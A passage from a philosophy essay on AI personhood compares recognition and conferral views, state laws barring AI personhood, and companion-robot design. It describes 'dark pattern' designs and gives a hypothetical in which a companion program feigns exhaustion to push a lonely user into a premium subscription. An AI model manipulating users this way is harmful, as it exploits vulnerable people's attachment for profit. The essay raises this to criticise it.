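On the recognition view, a ban on AI personhood does not change whether any AI is morally a person. The ban prevents a mistake if no AI is a person, but if some AI is one day a person, Utah will be wrong about it, as the Canadian court was wrong about women. Someone who holds this view can still support a ban now if she thinks that today's machines feel nothing and that companies would abuse the status.

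On the conferral view, the effect of Utah's law depends on who confers personhood. If the state does, the law makes it true that no AI in Utah is a person, though a robot might become one by crossing into Nevada. A later legislature that repealed the law would not be correcting an error. If the wider community confers personhood, the law is only evidence, possibly outdated, of what the community accepts. If a single owner can confer it, the law does not affect whether a robot is a person and only prevents courts from recognizing it as one.

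The Ohio bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient". A legislature can bar AI systems from marrying, but its declaration has no effect on whether they feel anything, just as declaring that lobsters feel no pain would not change what they feel when boiled. It would also be strange for a conferralist to want this declaration, since it suggests that what AI systems feel bears on whether they should be persons.

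### Designing a robot to be accepted

None of these laws stops people from growing attached to machines, and a company has good reasons to encourage that attachment. Leibo and colleagues write about "dark patterns", designs that exploit our psychological biases to steer us into harmful actions we would not otherwise take. Companion AI is well suited to this because we follow the unwritten rules of friendship without thinking. Friends remember birthdays and the names of our relatives, so a companion program stores them. In a two-month study that Leibo and colleagues cite, children found companion robots more engaging when the robots had a lasting memory.

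Designers can also keep the program's personality stable, because some users stop regarding it as a unique individual when its character changes. They can give it a body or a distinctive voice. They can give it apparent weaknesses, such as a need to "rest", which draw on our instinct to protect children. These choices make users more likely to feel obligations to the program, and people who feel obliged are easy to exploit. For example, a companion program could tell a lonely woman that it is exhausted and that the premium subscription would let it sleep, and she would probably pay if she had come to think of it as her child.

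Leibo and colleagues warn that loneliness makes people more vulnerable to such designs, and that nobody has yet done rigorous long-term studies of AI companions. They can also criticise the designs on their own pragmatist terms, because a norm of treating these products as persons would do harm. But if the designs persuaded nearly everybody to accept the machines as persons, Leibo and colleagues could call the norm bad without being able to say that people were mistaken about the machines.

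The scale is also new, because if one owner's acceptance makes a person, a company that sells a million lovable robots has produced a million persons. McLane Middleton's *What Exactly Does It Mean to Give a Robot Citizenship?* notes that American citizens can vote, sit on juries and hold public office, which companies cannot, so a maker of robot citizens would gain access to all three through robots it controls. If robots like Sophia could vote, a million of them running the same software could decide an election.

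A companion robot's manufacturer would also have a problem if it took conferral seriously. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that we cannot treat something as both a tool and a colleague. The manufacturer has to try, because it wants the customer to love the robot and also to buy a new one in three years. If her love made the robot a person, trading it in would be a form of slave trading. In practice the company wants attachment without personhood, so it has good reason to make robots lovable and to lobby for laws like Utah's.

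Leibo and colleagues also fear that admitting machines to the category of persons could lessen the value of being human. Robots that really were persons would not do this, just as new babies do not make the rest of us worth less. The fear makes most sense if the machines are something like forged banknotes, which reduce the value of real money. But the idea of a forged person is hard to explain if acceptance is all there is to being a real one.

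### Acceptance that is free and informed

A conferralist can reply that acceptance counts only when people give it freely and knowingly. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged note in good faith would have refused it if he had known who printed it. A promise obtained by fraud does not bind in the usual way. Perhaps acceptance engineered by a company is void for the same reason.

This reply would deal with cases like Taneko Suzuki's. She accepts Fuko partly because she believes it understands her, and if it does not, her acceptance rests on a mistake. But the reply would not deal with Foerst, who worked in the laboratory that built Kismet, knew how its face produced its effect, and bonded with it anyway. A customer might also read the company's design documents, understand every trick, and still decide to love the robot. Her acceptance would be fully free and informed, so the reply would imply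 that the robot is a person.

The conferralist could add that, for their acceptance to count, people must also know whether the robot feels anything, which is surely the most important thing to know. But if knowing this should change their minds, personhood again depends on a fact about the robot. If it need not change their minds, it is hard to see why not knowing made their acceptance void.

The rule also doesn't address refusals to recognize someone as a person. The slaveholders who denied that enslaved people were persons did so freely, and many of them knew the people they enslaved very well.

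Parents do not fit the rule either. A baby's large eyes and first smiles win them over before they have had time to reflect, and when she wakes them at night they are neither well informed nor free to walk away. One important difference between a baby and a companion robot is that nobody designed the baby to make money out of her parents. Another is that something really is wrong when she cries.
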